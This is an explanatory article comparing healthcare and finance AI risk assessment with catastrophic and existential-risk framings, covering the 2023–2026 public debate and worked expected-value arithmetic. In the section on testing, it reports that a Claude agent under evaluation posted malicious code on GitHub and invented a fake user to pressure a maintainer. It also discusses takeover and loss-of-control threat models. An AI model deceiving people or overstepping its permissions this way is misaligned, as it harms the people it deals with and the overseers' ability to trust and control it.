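# Assessing AI risk in healthcare and finance: sector methods compared with catastrophic-risk framings

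## Two framings of AI risk and the words used to assess it

AI risk assessment means working out how an AI system could cause harm, how likely and serious that harm would be, and whether the system is still fit to use. Hospitals and banks had methods for this long before modern AI because they had to judge medical devices and lending models. A newer set of methods has been developed for the most capable AI models. The people who work on these methods worry mostly about disasters, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can switch off. The two groups use many of the same words, but not always with the same meanings.

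A hospital and a bank may both build on the same foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The hospital uses it to suggest drug doses, and the bank uses it to help decide loan applications. One assessor asks how often the dosing tool suggests a wrong dose and how often the lending tool rejects a borrower who would have repaid. Another asks whether the underlying model could act outside human direction or help someone cause a mass-casualty event. A good result on one assessment doesn't establish a good result on the other. A dosing tool with a tiny error rate may run on a model that gives competent help with a pathogen, and a model that performs poorly at biology may still misplace a decimal point in an order for a blood thinner.

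In the **sector framing**, AI risk means the harms of a particular system in a particular use, assessed under the rules of that sector. Examples include wrong doses in healthcare and refused borrowers in finance. In the **catastrophic framing**, AI risk means chiefly the chance of rare outcomes of very large scale, such as mass casualties or human extinction.

### The vocabulary

The most careful definitions come from a standard for device makers, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines **harm** as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a **hazard** as a potential source of harm. In a **hazardous situation**, somebody is exposed to a hazard. For example, a wrong dose recommendation is a hazard, a nurse giving a patient that dose creates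 a hazardous situation, and the bleeding that follows the overdose is a harm.

This definition of harm fits banking poorly. A creditworthy borrower who is refused a loan suffers no injury or property damage, yet an assessor of a lending tool is supposed to catch such refusals. In finance, the definition also has to include monetary loss and unfair treatment.

**Risk** is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Tartal, in *Risk Basics For Medical Devices*, a set of training slides from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), says the agency's device centre has no statutory or regulatory definition of the word and relies on ISO's. Tartal calculates the probability of harm as P1 × P2, where P1 is the chance that a hazardous situation arises and P2 is the chance that the situation leads to harm. In the slides' example, heavy traffic is the hazard, a distracted driver running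 into the car in front is the hazardous situation, and a large dent is the harm.

The same calculation works for a dosing tool. Suppose that one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and reaches the patient, so P1 is 0.001, and that one in 20 of those patients is harmed, so P2 is 0.05. Their product, P, is 0.00005, or one injury per 20,000 recommendations. A hospital that issues 100,000 recommendations a year should expect five injuries. If a pharmacist catches half of the errors that now reach patients, P1 halves and the expected number of injuries falls to 2.5 a year. Severity needs to be recorded separately because P is the same whether the injuries are rashes or deaths.

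**Tail risk** is the risk from outcomes that are improbable but very severe. For example, one hypothetical system might injure five people every year, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of injuring 5,000 people and otherwise injures nobody. Both average five injuries a year. After ten years, the first has fifty injuries on record, while the second has a 99% chance of having none (0.999 to the tenth power is about 0.99). An assessor who relies on incident reports will therefore learn almost nothing about the second system's risk.

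**Intended use** is the use a manufacturer offers a product for, as described in the product's specifications and instructions. ISO lists its typical elements, including the medical indication, patients, users and setting. The dosing tool's intended use might be to suggest doses of one blood thinner for adult inpatients, for a pharmacist to check. If a doctor asks the tool about a newborn, its test results no longer apply.

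The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, defines a **foundation model** as a general-purpose model designed to be adaptable to a wide range of later tasks. The model underlying the hospital's tool and the bank's tool is an example. The report's glossary also defines an **AI agent** as a system that uses tools and interacts with its environment to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. A bank's chatbot is an agent in this sense if it works out whether a customer deserves a refund and then pays it, but not if it only explains a late fee.

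**Catastrophic risk** is the risk of widespread and very serious harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example, though developers and lawmakers set different thresholds. **Existential risk** is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, most obviously through extinction. A pandemic that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential if societies recovered.

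Chin's work also shows that "hazard" can mean very different things. In a hospital, the hazard is usually a failure, such as a miscalculated dose. Chin's account of biological weapons treats a working capability as the hazard. The model has enough biological knowledge to help a medical researcher or an attacker, somebody releases an agent, and many people die. Making a model more accurate reduces the dosing hazard but can increase the weapons hazard. An assessor who reads "we reduced hazards" in a supplier's document should find out which kind the supplier meant.

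"Systemic risk" has at least three meanings. Bank supervisors use it for the danger that many institutions fail together, which "system-wide risk" describes more clearly. The EU's AI Act uses it for risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for risks that arise as widespread use of AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, including effects on jobs.

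### What each framing examines, and who answers for it

| | Sector framing | Catastrophic framing |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One product in one use, such as a dosing tool on adult wards | A model, or a class of models, across all the uses people could make of it |
| Harm that counts | Injuries, monetary losses and unfair refusals, person by person | Mass casualties, severe disruption of society, lasting loss of human control |
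| Usual evidence | Tests on real cases, error rates, incident reports, complaints | Tests for dangerous capabilities, laboratory experiments, scenario models, expert judgement |
| Who is answerable | The manufacturer, the hospital or bank, and the professional who acts on the output | Chiefly the model's developer |

The sector framing is clearer about who is answerable for risk, though it doesn't settle the question completely. ISO requires the manufacturer to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify what level is acceptable. It also doesn't cover decisions to use a device in a particular procedure, some of which only a qualified practitioner who knows the patient can make. So a hospital can buy a device whose maker fully followed the standard and still have most of its own assessment to do.

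For catastrophic risks, AI developers largely write their own rules. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These frameworks set out how a company will test its most capable models and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Most such practices were still voluntary at the time of the report, although a few legal regimes had begun to require some of them. The report also describes the evidence as robust for harms such as AI-generated media, but dependent on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks that may come with future capabilities.

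The main authorities are these:

- The **FDA** regulates medical devices in the United States, including software that counts as a device.
- The **Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA)** does the same in the United Kingdom.
- The **US bank agencies**, chiefly the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, supervise banks and the way they manage their models.
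- The **Bank of England** supervises the soundness of UK banks and watches over the stability of the financial system.
- The **Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)** regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets.
- The European Commission's **AI Office** oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act.
- The US **Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)** and the UK **AI Security Institute** evaluate frontier models, meaning the most capable ones.

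The bodies that deal with frontier models differ in the dangers they look for. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that CAISI concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the mandate of South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

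### The dispute since 2023

The dispute between the two framings took its current form in spring 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, by critics of large language models, replied that AI's harms were "real and present" and came from the people and companies that deploy automated systems.

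On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a much shorter text, a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. In the same release, the Center also called it crucial to address the harms people were already feeling.

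Objections followed within a day. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, accepted that advances in AI might be raising the chance of extinction, but argued that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation without dominating it. A few weeks later, Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that such talk helped technology firms and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, counted the journal among critics who wanted to push the question of existential risk aside or into the distant future. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, took the middle position that people could discuss both doomsday risks and present harms.

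The 2023 texts have more in common than the headlines suggest. The Center for AI Safety accepted that present harms matter, and Lazar and colleagues accepted that precautions against future harms make sense. They disagreed about what should come first and who benefits from putting extinction risk first.

Two publications reopened the argument in 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within about two years, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) responded to both by sorting AI risks into two levels, observable and speculative. The observable risks included job displacement, amplified bias and concentrated power. The speculative risks, which El Louadi marked "none observed", included misaligned superintelligence and AI that repeatedly improves itself.

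That entry relies on evidence that ends in November 2025, and part of it is now out of date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reported in July that AI behaviour which undermines human control had become a major practical obstacle to safety testing. It also reported that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI. An assessor can therefore no longer treat the whole subject as unobserved, although neither finding amounts to a misaligned superintelligence.

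The argument reached television in 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, considered some of Coxon's account true and some speculative, and argued that constant focus on the end of the world had made AI's real harms worse. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, wrote that the AI industry itself had imposed the extinction story. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) argued that exaggerated claims for AI had encouraged its use in health care before it was ready, among people inclined to accept its output even when it was wrong.

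Experts also disagree about loss of control. Some consider it implausible, and others think it could plausibly result in extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. In October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* found "weak plausibility" for such scenarios and gave that as a reason to keep monitoring the capabilities that would enable them. Overseers have limited staff and money, so these judgements affect what work they leave undone.

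### Systems that act

As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical knowledge that an attacker could misuse, and new models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software more than tenfold, according to the *2026 Singapore Consensus*. Doubts about agents' reliability and security still hold back their adoption.

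This makes some recent reference works out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* only covers evidence from before December 2025, and it describes agents as losing track of longer tasks, which is no longer true of the best systems. Its judgement that AI lacked the capabilities for loss of control was based partly on that description, so an assessor should not quote that judgement as current.

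Its list of what to look for in a deployment has held up better. The experts ask how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. They include financial systems among the critical settings and the authority to start financial transactions among the permissions. A bank that lets its agent move money without a person's approval has therefore changed its risk under both framings, even if its risk committee discussed only the cost of a wrong payment.

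## Choosing where to start: the arguments for each framing

The fullest case for overseers to start with particular systems in particular uses is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet. They argue that its effects may be enormous but will take decades to arrive, because people have to build products, test them and reorganise their work around them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) later added that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

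Proponents of the sector framing make four arguments. The first is that assessors can measure the harms of a system in use. The second is that someone is already accountable for those harms, and a regulator already has the power to act. The third is that people can test a remedy before they rely on it. The fourth is that nobody can reliably forecast events that have never happened. A reader can accept some of these arguments and reject others, and people who put catastrophe first have a different reply to each.

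### Measuring harm and finding who answers for it

The hospital software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor recount that in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which physicians use to treat sepsis. In testing, the tool was therefore partly repeating a diagnosis that a doctor had already made, and on the ward that information came too late to help.

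This failure was serious, but it supports the sector framing because hospitals could measure it. They could compare the alerts with the patients who turned out to have sepsis, count the misses and trace part of the fault to a single input. In a hospital with 300 sepsis patients a year, a tool that misses two-thirds of them gives no warning for 200. Anyone with access to the records can check that number, whereas nobody can make a similar count for loss of human control.

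People who put catastrophe first accept all this but reply that some harms leave no chance to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor's own financial example shows the difficulty. Automated high-speed trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, and regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. Regulating after the crash was tolerable because the financial system survived, but waiting until after an engineered pandemic would not be. With a tail risk of that kind, the absence of earlier incidents is little reassurance.

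The sector framing has much stronger legal powers behind it than the catastrophic-risk framing. The FDA already supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk uses. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators are right to concentrate on the use of AI rather than its development, because the same capability can be harmless or harmful depending on facts the developer never sees. For example, a persuasive email could be marketing or part of a fraud, and the information available to the model that writes it may not show which. The maker of a foundation model also cannot foresee every hospital ward and loan desk where people will use it. On this view, the people who know the setting should have the main duty to prevent harm.

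But a sector regulator has little power outside its sector. The FDA can act on a faulty dosing tool because the tool is a medical device, but an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network from outside is not one. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses several incidents from 2026, including a June breach of an Australian government health portal, and argues that such events could go unreported unless regulators interpret the Act in light of its purpose.

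Banks and AI developers also face different incentives. A bank that refuses good borrowers loses their business and may have to explain itself to a supervisor. Kolt (2024), in a law review article on large-scale AI risks, argued that AI developers are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms their systems cause, and that competition pushes them to build the most capable system despite those harms. Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried because they expect accidents to do most of their damage locally, where voters and regulators will notice. However, their argument leaves out misuse, where the developer is furthest removed from the victim.

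Aviation regulators oversee both aircraft and their use. As Lawfare pointed out soon after the 2023 US executive order on AI, the Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft before it flies, and other rules cover who may fly it, how to maintain it and where it may land. The comparison weakens the claim that use is the right place to regulate, but use may still be a good place to start.

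### Testable remedies, resilience and the speed of change

A hospital can run a corrected sepsis tool alongside the old one and see which misses fewer patients. A bank can try a new fraud filter on last year's transactions. Narayanan and Kapoor extend this reasoning to deliberate attacks. Email filters, browser protections and staff training have improved over decades of use against human fraudsters, and defenders can adapt them to fraudsters who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider safeguards inside the model weaker because attackers can split a harmful job into steps that look innocent.

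They call the general strategy **resilience**: preparing so that a shock does less damage. Many of its measures would help whatever AI turns out to be, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, reporting of adverse events and more technical expertise in government. They oppose **nonproliferation**, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or a ban on models that anyone can download. They argue that the knowledge has already spread too widely for such limits to hold. They also expect limits to leave many products relying on a few models, so that one flaw would expose them all, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

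Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this choice has a drawback. Some of the measures they favour, such as open release of models, could make a superintelligent system (generally meaning AI far more capable than humans) harder to control if anybody built one. Restrictions that might contain such a system would concentrate power in a few companies and governments, which worries them more. A compromise between the two approaches doesn't work for these policies.

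By 2026 they had conceded more. The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them that AI was changing the labour market slowly, but thought that cyberattacks and biological weapons justified "extraordinary" government action. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which lists three marks of an extraordinary measure: it restricts people on the basis of anticipated harm, burdens companies that are not directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They still preferred resilience, but accepted that attackers don't have to go through organisations' slow process of adopting technology, that schools, hospitals and power grids are under-defended, and that governments have done little to build the resilience they recommend.

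The first of those concessions matters most to a hospital. Slow adoption gives it years to decide whether to buy a diagnostic tool, but doesn't protect it from a criminal who already uses AI. So the argument from slow adoption, which is central to the 2025 essay, covers the hospital's own systems but not the systems that other people may use against it. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, adds that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

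In November 2026, Paul Christiano warned an audience in Toronto that the next three years carried "a high risk of an AI takeover" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reported that Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter on Earth, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

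A week later, Christiano said in an interview that the risk of AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In the interview, which Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano also gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Christiano spoke as a private citizen and conceded that few people shared the view that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft.

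Narayanan and Kapoor's position has moved in response to this kind of progress, though not as far as Christiano's. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the normal-technology view holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as **recursive self-improvement**, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They distinguish tasks with a checkable answer, where AI has improved very quickly, from open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the AI research papers that agents wrote. That result will soon be out of date, and they plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

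The disagreement about speed depends largely on whether success on tasks with checkable answers carries over to open-ended ones. A proof can be checked, so a skeptic can accept all the mathematical results and still doubt that the same systems could run a research programme. If the success does carry over, Christiano's timetable becomes much easier to believe, and sector regulators will have far less time than their methods assume.

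The second main disagreement is about testing. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that a system that pursued its instructions recklessly would fail in minor roles long before anybody trusted it with important ones. Christiano's example in Toronto was a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute was evaluating earlier in 2026. Field reports that the agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub and invented a second user to pressure the human maintainer into accepting it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the evaluation worked, since it exposed the behaviour. It is less reassuring that the agent reached a real maintainer before anyone had approved it for any use.

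### Forecasts without precedents, and what they do to the arithmetic

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe are personal judgements, because forecasters have neither past cases, as insurers do for car accidents, nor an exact model, as poker players do for a deck of cards. The wide spread of such judgements supports their argument. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a forecasting tournament in which the median specialist in biological risk gave a 1% chance of human extinction from engineered pathogens, while the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong record of predictions, gave 0.01%. These estimates differ a hundredfold, and a hospital would not set a drug's dose using death-rate estimates that far apart.

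Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, a speculative risk. They use "speculative" to mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before later measurements settled whether it would. The example is awkward for them because astronomers treated a speculative 2% as a reason to start measuring at once. But Narayanan and Kapoor also favour more research on AI risks, so the dispute is over what else a government should do while it waits for the results.

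A common approach is to compare how many lives each measure would be expected to save. Suppose a government can fund only one of two measures (all figures here are invented). Better checks on clinical AI would cut 1,000 deaths a year by 20%, saving 200 lives. Better controls on foundation models would reduce the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people from 0.2% to 0.198%, a relative cut of 1%. At 0.2%, the expected toll is 20,000 deaths a year (10,000,000 × 0.002), so a 1% cut would also save an expected 200 lives a year.

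The tie is fragile. The table shows the expected lives saved each year by the controls on foundation models, for comparison with the 200 saved by the clinical checks.

| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | Controls cut it by 0.1% | Controls cut it by 1% | Controls cut it by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

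Whether the clinical checks or the controls do better depends on the yearly chance of a catastrophe, *p*, and the share of that chance that the controls remove, *r*. The two are equal when *p* × *r* is 0.00002, and the clinical checks do better below that value. Across the values considered, the result ranges from a 100-fold advantage for the clinical checks to a 500-fold advantage for the controls.

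*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* estimates *p* for one kind of catastrophe, a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If the invented catastrophe had either of those yearly chances, controls would beat the clinical checks if they cut that chance by 1%, but would lose to them if they cut it by only 0.1%. The experts' figures can't go straight into the table, though, because an epidemic that kills 10 million people must be rarer than one that kills 100,000.

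GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. On those assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which means 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. (Dividing the deaths by the increase in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.) A control that removed 1% of that additional risk would save 120 expected lives a year, and one that removed 2% would save 240. Even with this estimate of the danger, the comparison with the clinical checks still depends on a single percentage point in the control's effect.

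That effect, *r*, is harder to estimate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, an account of the same expert survey, reports that participants also estimated how various safeguards would change the risk. It was sensible to ask, but the answers are opinions about how well untried measures would work against an event that hasn't happened. By contrast, hospitals could test the 20% figure for the clinical checks by introducing the checks in stages and counting the outcomes.

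The value of *r* might even be negative. Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation could make catastrophe more likely by leaving everyone dependent on a few models and a single line of defence. If a control raised the 0.2% chance by 1%, expected deaths would rise by 200 a year. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the method itself. People disagree about how bad extinction would be, particularly about whether to count everyone who might have lived afterwards, and an unlimited loss outweighs every other term in the calculation. They prefer policies that do some good, or at least no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

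People who put catastrophe first reply that refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the decision. A government that funds only the clinical checks behaves as though *p* × *r* were below 0.00002. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature's 2023 editorial against doomsday talk, takes its name from the principle that the larger the possible harm, the less evidence people should demand before taking it seriously.

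Both replies have merit, and the calculation is most useful for showing what somebody has to believe. If the controls cut the chance of ten million deaths by 1%, a person who prefers the clinical checks has to think that chance is below 0.2% a year. Christiano's 10% is fifty times that, although his figure is for a takeover, which isn't the same event. Somebody who accepts a figure close to his can be quite pessimistic about the controls and still put them first, but a calculation based on that figure won't persuade anyone who thinks it has no basis.

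### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

Another argument for the sector framing, which doesn't depend on probabilities, is that talk of extinction uses up scarce attention. El Louadi makes a strong version of this argument, claiming that policymakers divert money and effort to threats that don't exist and that the public comes to accept present harms as necessary to avert an apocalypse. El Louadi doesn't measure these effects.

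Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part about public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Hoes and Gilardi registered all 69 hypotheses in advance, which prevented them from choosing a favourable test afterwards.

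Participants then rated AI's *capability* to cause various outcomes, how *likely* those outcomes were, and how large their *impact* would be. As expected, the doomsday headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

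| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after doomsday headlines | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

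The *P* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses tested. Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from a distraction effect, though only one is clearly distinguishable from chance. The exception is the impact rating in the second study, where the doomsday headlines seemed to make immediate harms look less serious. That result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold, and it didn't recur in the larger third study. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

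This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which reading about extinction makes a person care less about bias or lost jobs. But the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples only for ideology and gender. Five headlines in one sitting are also a poor approximation of years of news coverage. More importantly, participants could rate both kinds of harm highly, so their ratings don't show how a regulator with one spare inspector would choose between them.

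*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, correctly says that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Some readers have taken the result too far. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites it to declare that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

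The closest available evidence on institutions is a count of the bills legislators propose. *The State of State AI 2025* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) reports that, of the US state bills it counted, 2.9% were on frontier or foundation models and another 5.4% were on "AI safety". Health accounted for 8.8%, employment for 9.6%, and automated or high-risk decisions for 11.7%. Finance accounted for only 0.4%, but legislators may just have seen less need for bills there because banks already have their own supervisors.

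In 2026, too, states legislated on both specific uses of AI and catastrophic risks. They had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found states still legislating on how insurers and clinicians use AI. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counted close to 100 chatbot bills across 34 states, at least a dozen of which became law. It also reported that Illinois became the third state with a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* describes lawmakers taking up chatbots, health systems, algorithmic pricing and frontier models in the same year.

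On this evidence, fear of extinction does not seem to have taken over the legislative agenda. But bills are easy to introduce, and the existence of a law doesn't show who, if anyone, enforces it. A proper test would track the staff and budgets of particular agencies before and after they took on catastrophic risks, and check whether inspections of ordinary products fell. Until somebody does that, the institutional version of the distraction claim will be neither proven nor disproven.

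### Who gains from each framing

El Louadi also argues that the catastrophic framing serves the largest AI companies by letting them present themselves as the only ones competent to manage a terrifying technology, and so escape stricter rules on competition and privacy. This is plausible, because licensing burdens a new company more than a rich one, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on powerful models to concentrate the market.

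*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the accusation premise by premise. Investment in AI did grow as talk of extinction grew, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. Extra investment also wouldn't necessarily take attention away from present harms. The paper does accept that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from present harms.

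The companies' conduct has no single explanation. Engine, which lobbies for startups, reports that OpenAI opposed earlier state bills on frontier models and then endorsed the one in Illinois, even though it goes beyond its predecessors by requiring outside audits from 2028. A company that profited from fear of catastrophe should have welcomed such laws from the start. But OpenAI praised the Illinois law as part of a *de facto* national standard, and a large company may well prefer one standard to fifty. Christiano's proposal is harder to explain as self-interest, because a developer that stopped improving its algorithms would give up what it competes on.

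The sector framing can serve developers' interests too. If responsibility lies mainly with whoever deploys a system, the hospital or bank is held responsible when a foundation model fails, even if only the developer could have prevented the failure. An assessor should therefore ask who benefits from any proposed division of responsibility, whichever framing it comes from. The answer is a reason to check the evidence more carefully, but it can't show whether the risk is real.

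Some people who believe in catastrophic risk have argued for talking about it less. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. They suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They also note that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of extinction warnings and rose in August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

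Trippenbach and colleagues want to use concern about everyday harms to build demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. It is uncertain whether that concern would lead to such rules. A parent who campaigns for age checks on chatbots may be satisfied with age checks, and a law that requires them does nothing about pathogens. Three states have also passed frontier laws without the mass movement that Trippenbach and colleagues consider necessary. Their tests are useful for planning a campaign but don't help an assessor decide which risk is greater, since the issues that move people can be quite different from the ones that endanger them.

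### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether the two framings, treated so far as rivals for the same staff and money, are separate at all. In the passages that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. **Decisive risk** is the familiar kind, an open takeover by something like an uncontrollable superintelligence. **Accumulative risk** comes from serious but smaller harms that build up, such as security weaknesses and the slow erosion of economic and political institutions.

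*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already made the related argument that present-day AI can act as a risk factor, meaning that it makes another existential danger more likely or harder to handle, in addition to the harm it does now. The paper proposes mechanisms by which this could happen but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later work.

A hospital may no longer be able to work without its software, a bank may have an unrepaired weakness in its payment system, and the public may have stopped believing official warnings. Each is a moderate problem for a different authority, but in a pandemic or a large cyberattack they would make one another worse. If Kasirzadeh is right, ordinary incident files contain some of the evidence about existential risk, and sector regulators reduce that risk whenever they fix the problems those files describe. They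 would still miss the combined danger if each authority read only its own files.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their priorities roughly match Kasirzadeh's accumulative category, with two reservations. Kasirzadeh's account relies heavily on attackers, while they worry more about companies and governments pursuing their ordinary interests. They also doubt that such harms, however serious, would add up to an existential catastrophe. This overlap covers only accumulative risk. If Christiano is right about a takeover, more accurate sepsis alerts and fairer loan decisions would do almost nothing to prevent it.

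## Assessing a clinical AI tool before patients are exposed to it

A hospital has to decide whether to introduce a particular AI tool, whichever framing of AI risk its managers prefer. The assessor states the intended use, determines whether the tool is legally a medical device, lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each, chooses controls, gathers evidence and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The order matters because an error rate means little until the assessor has specified which patients and users it covers.

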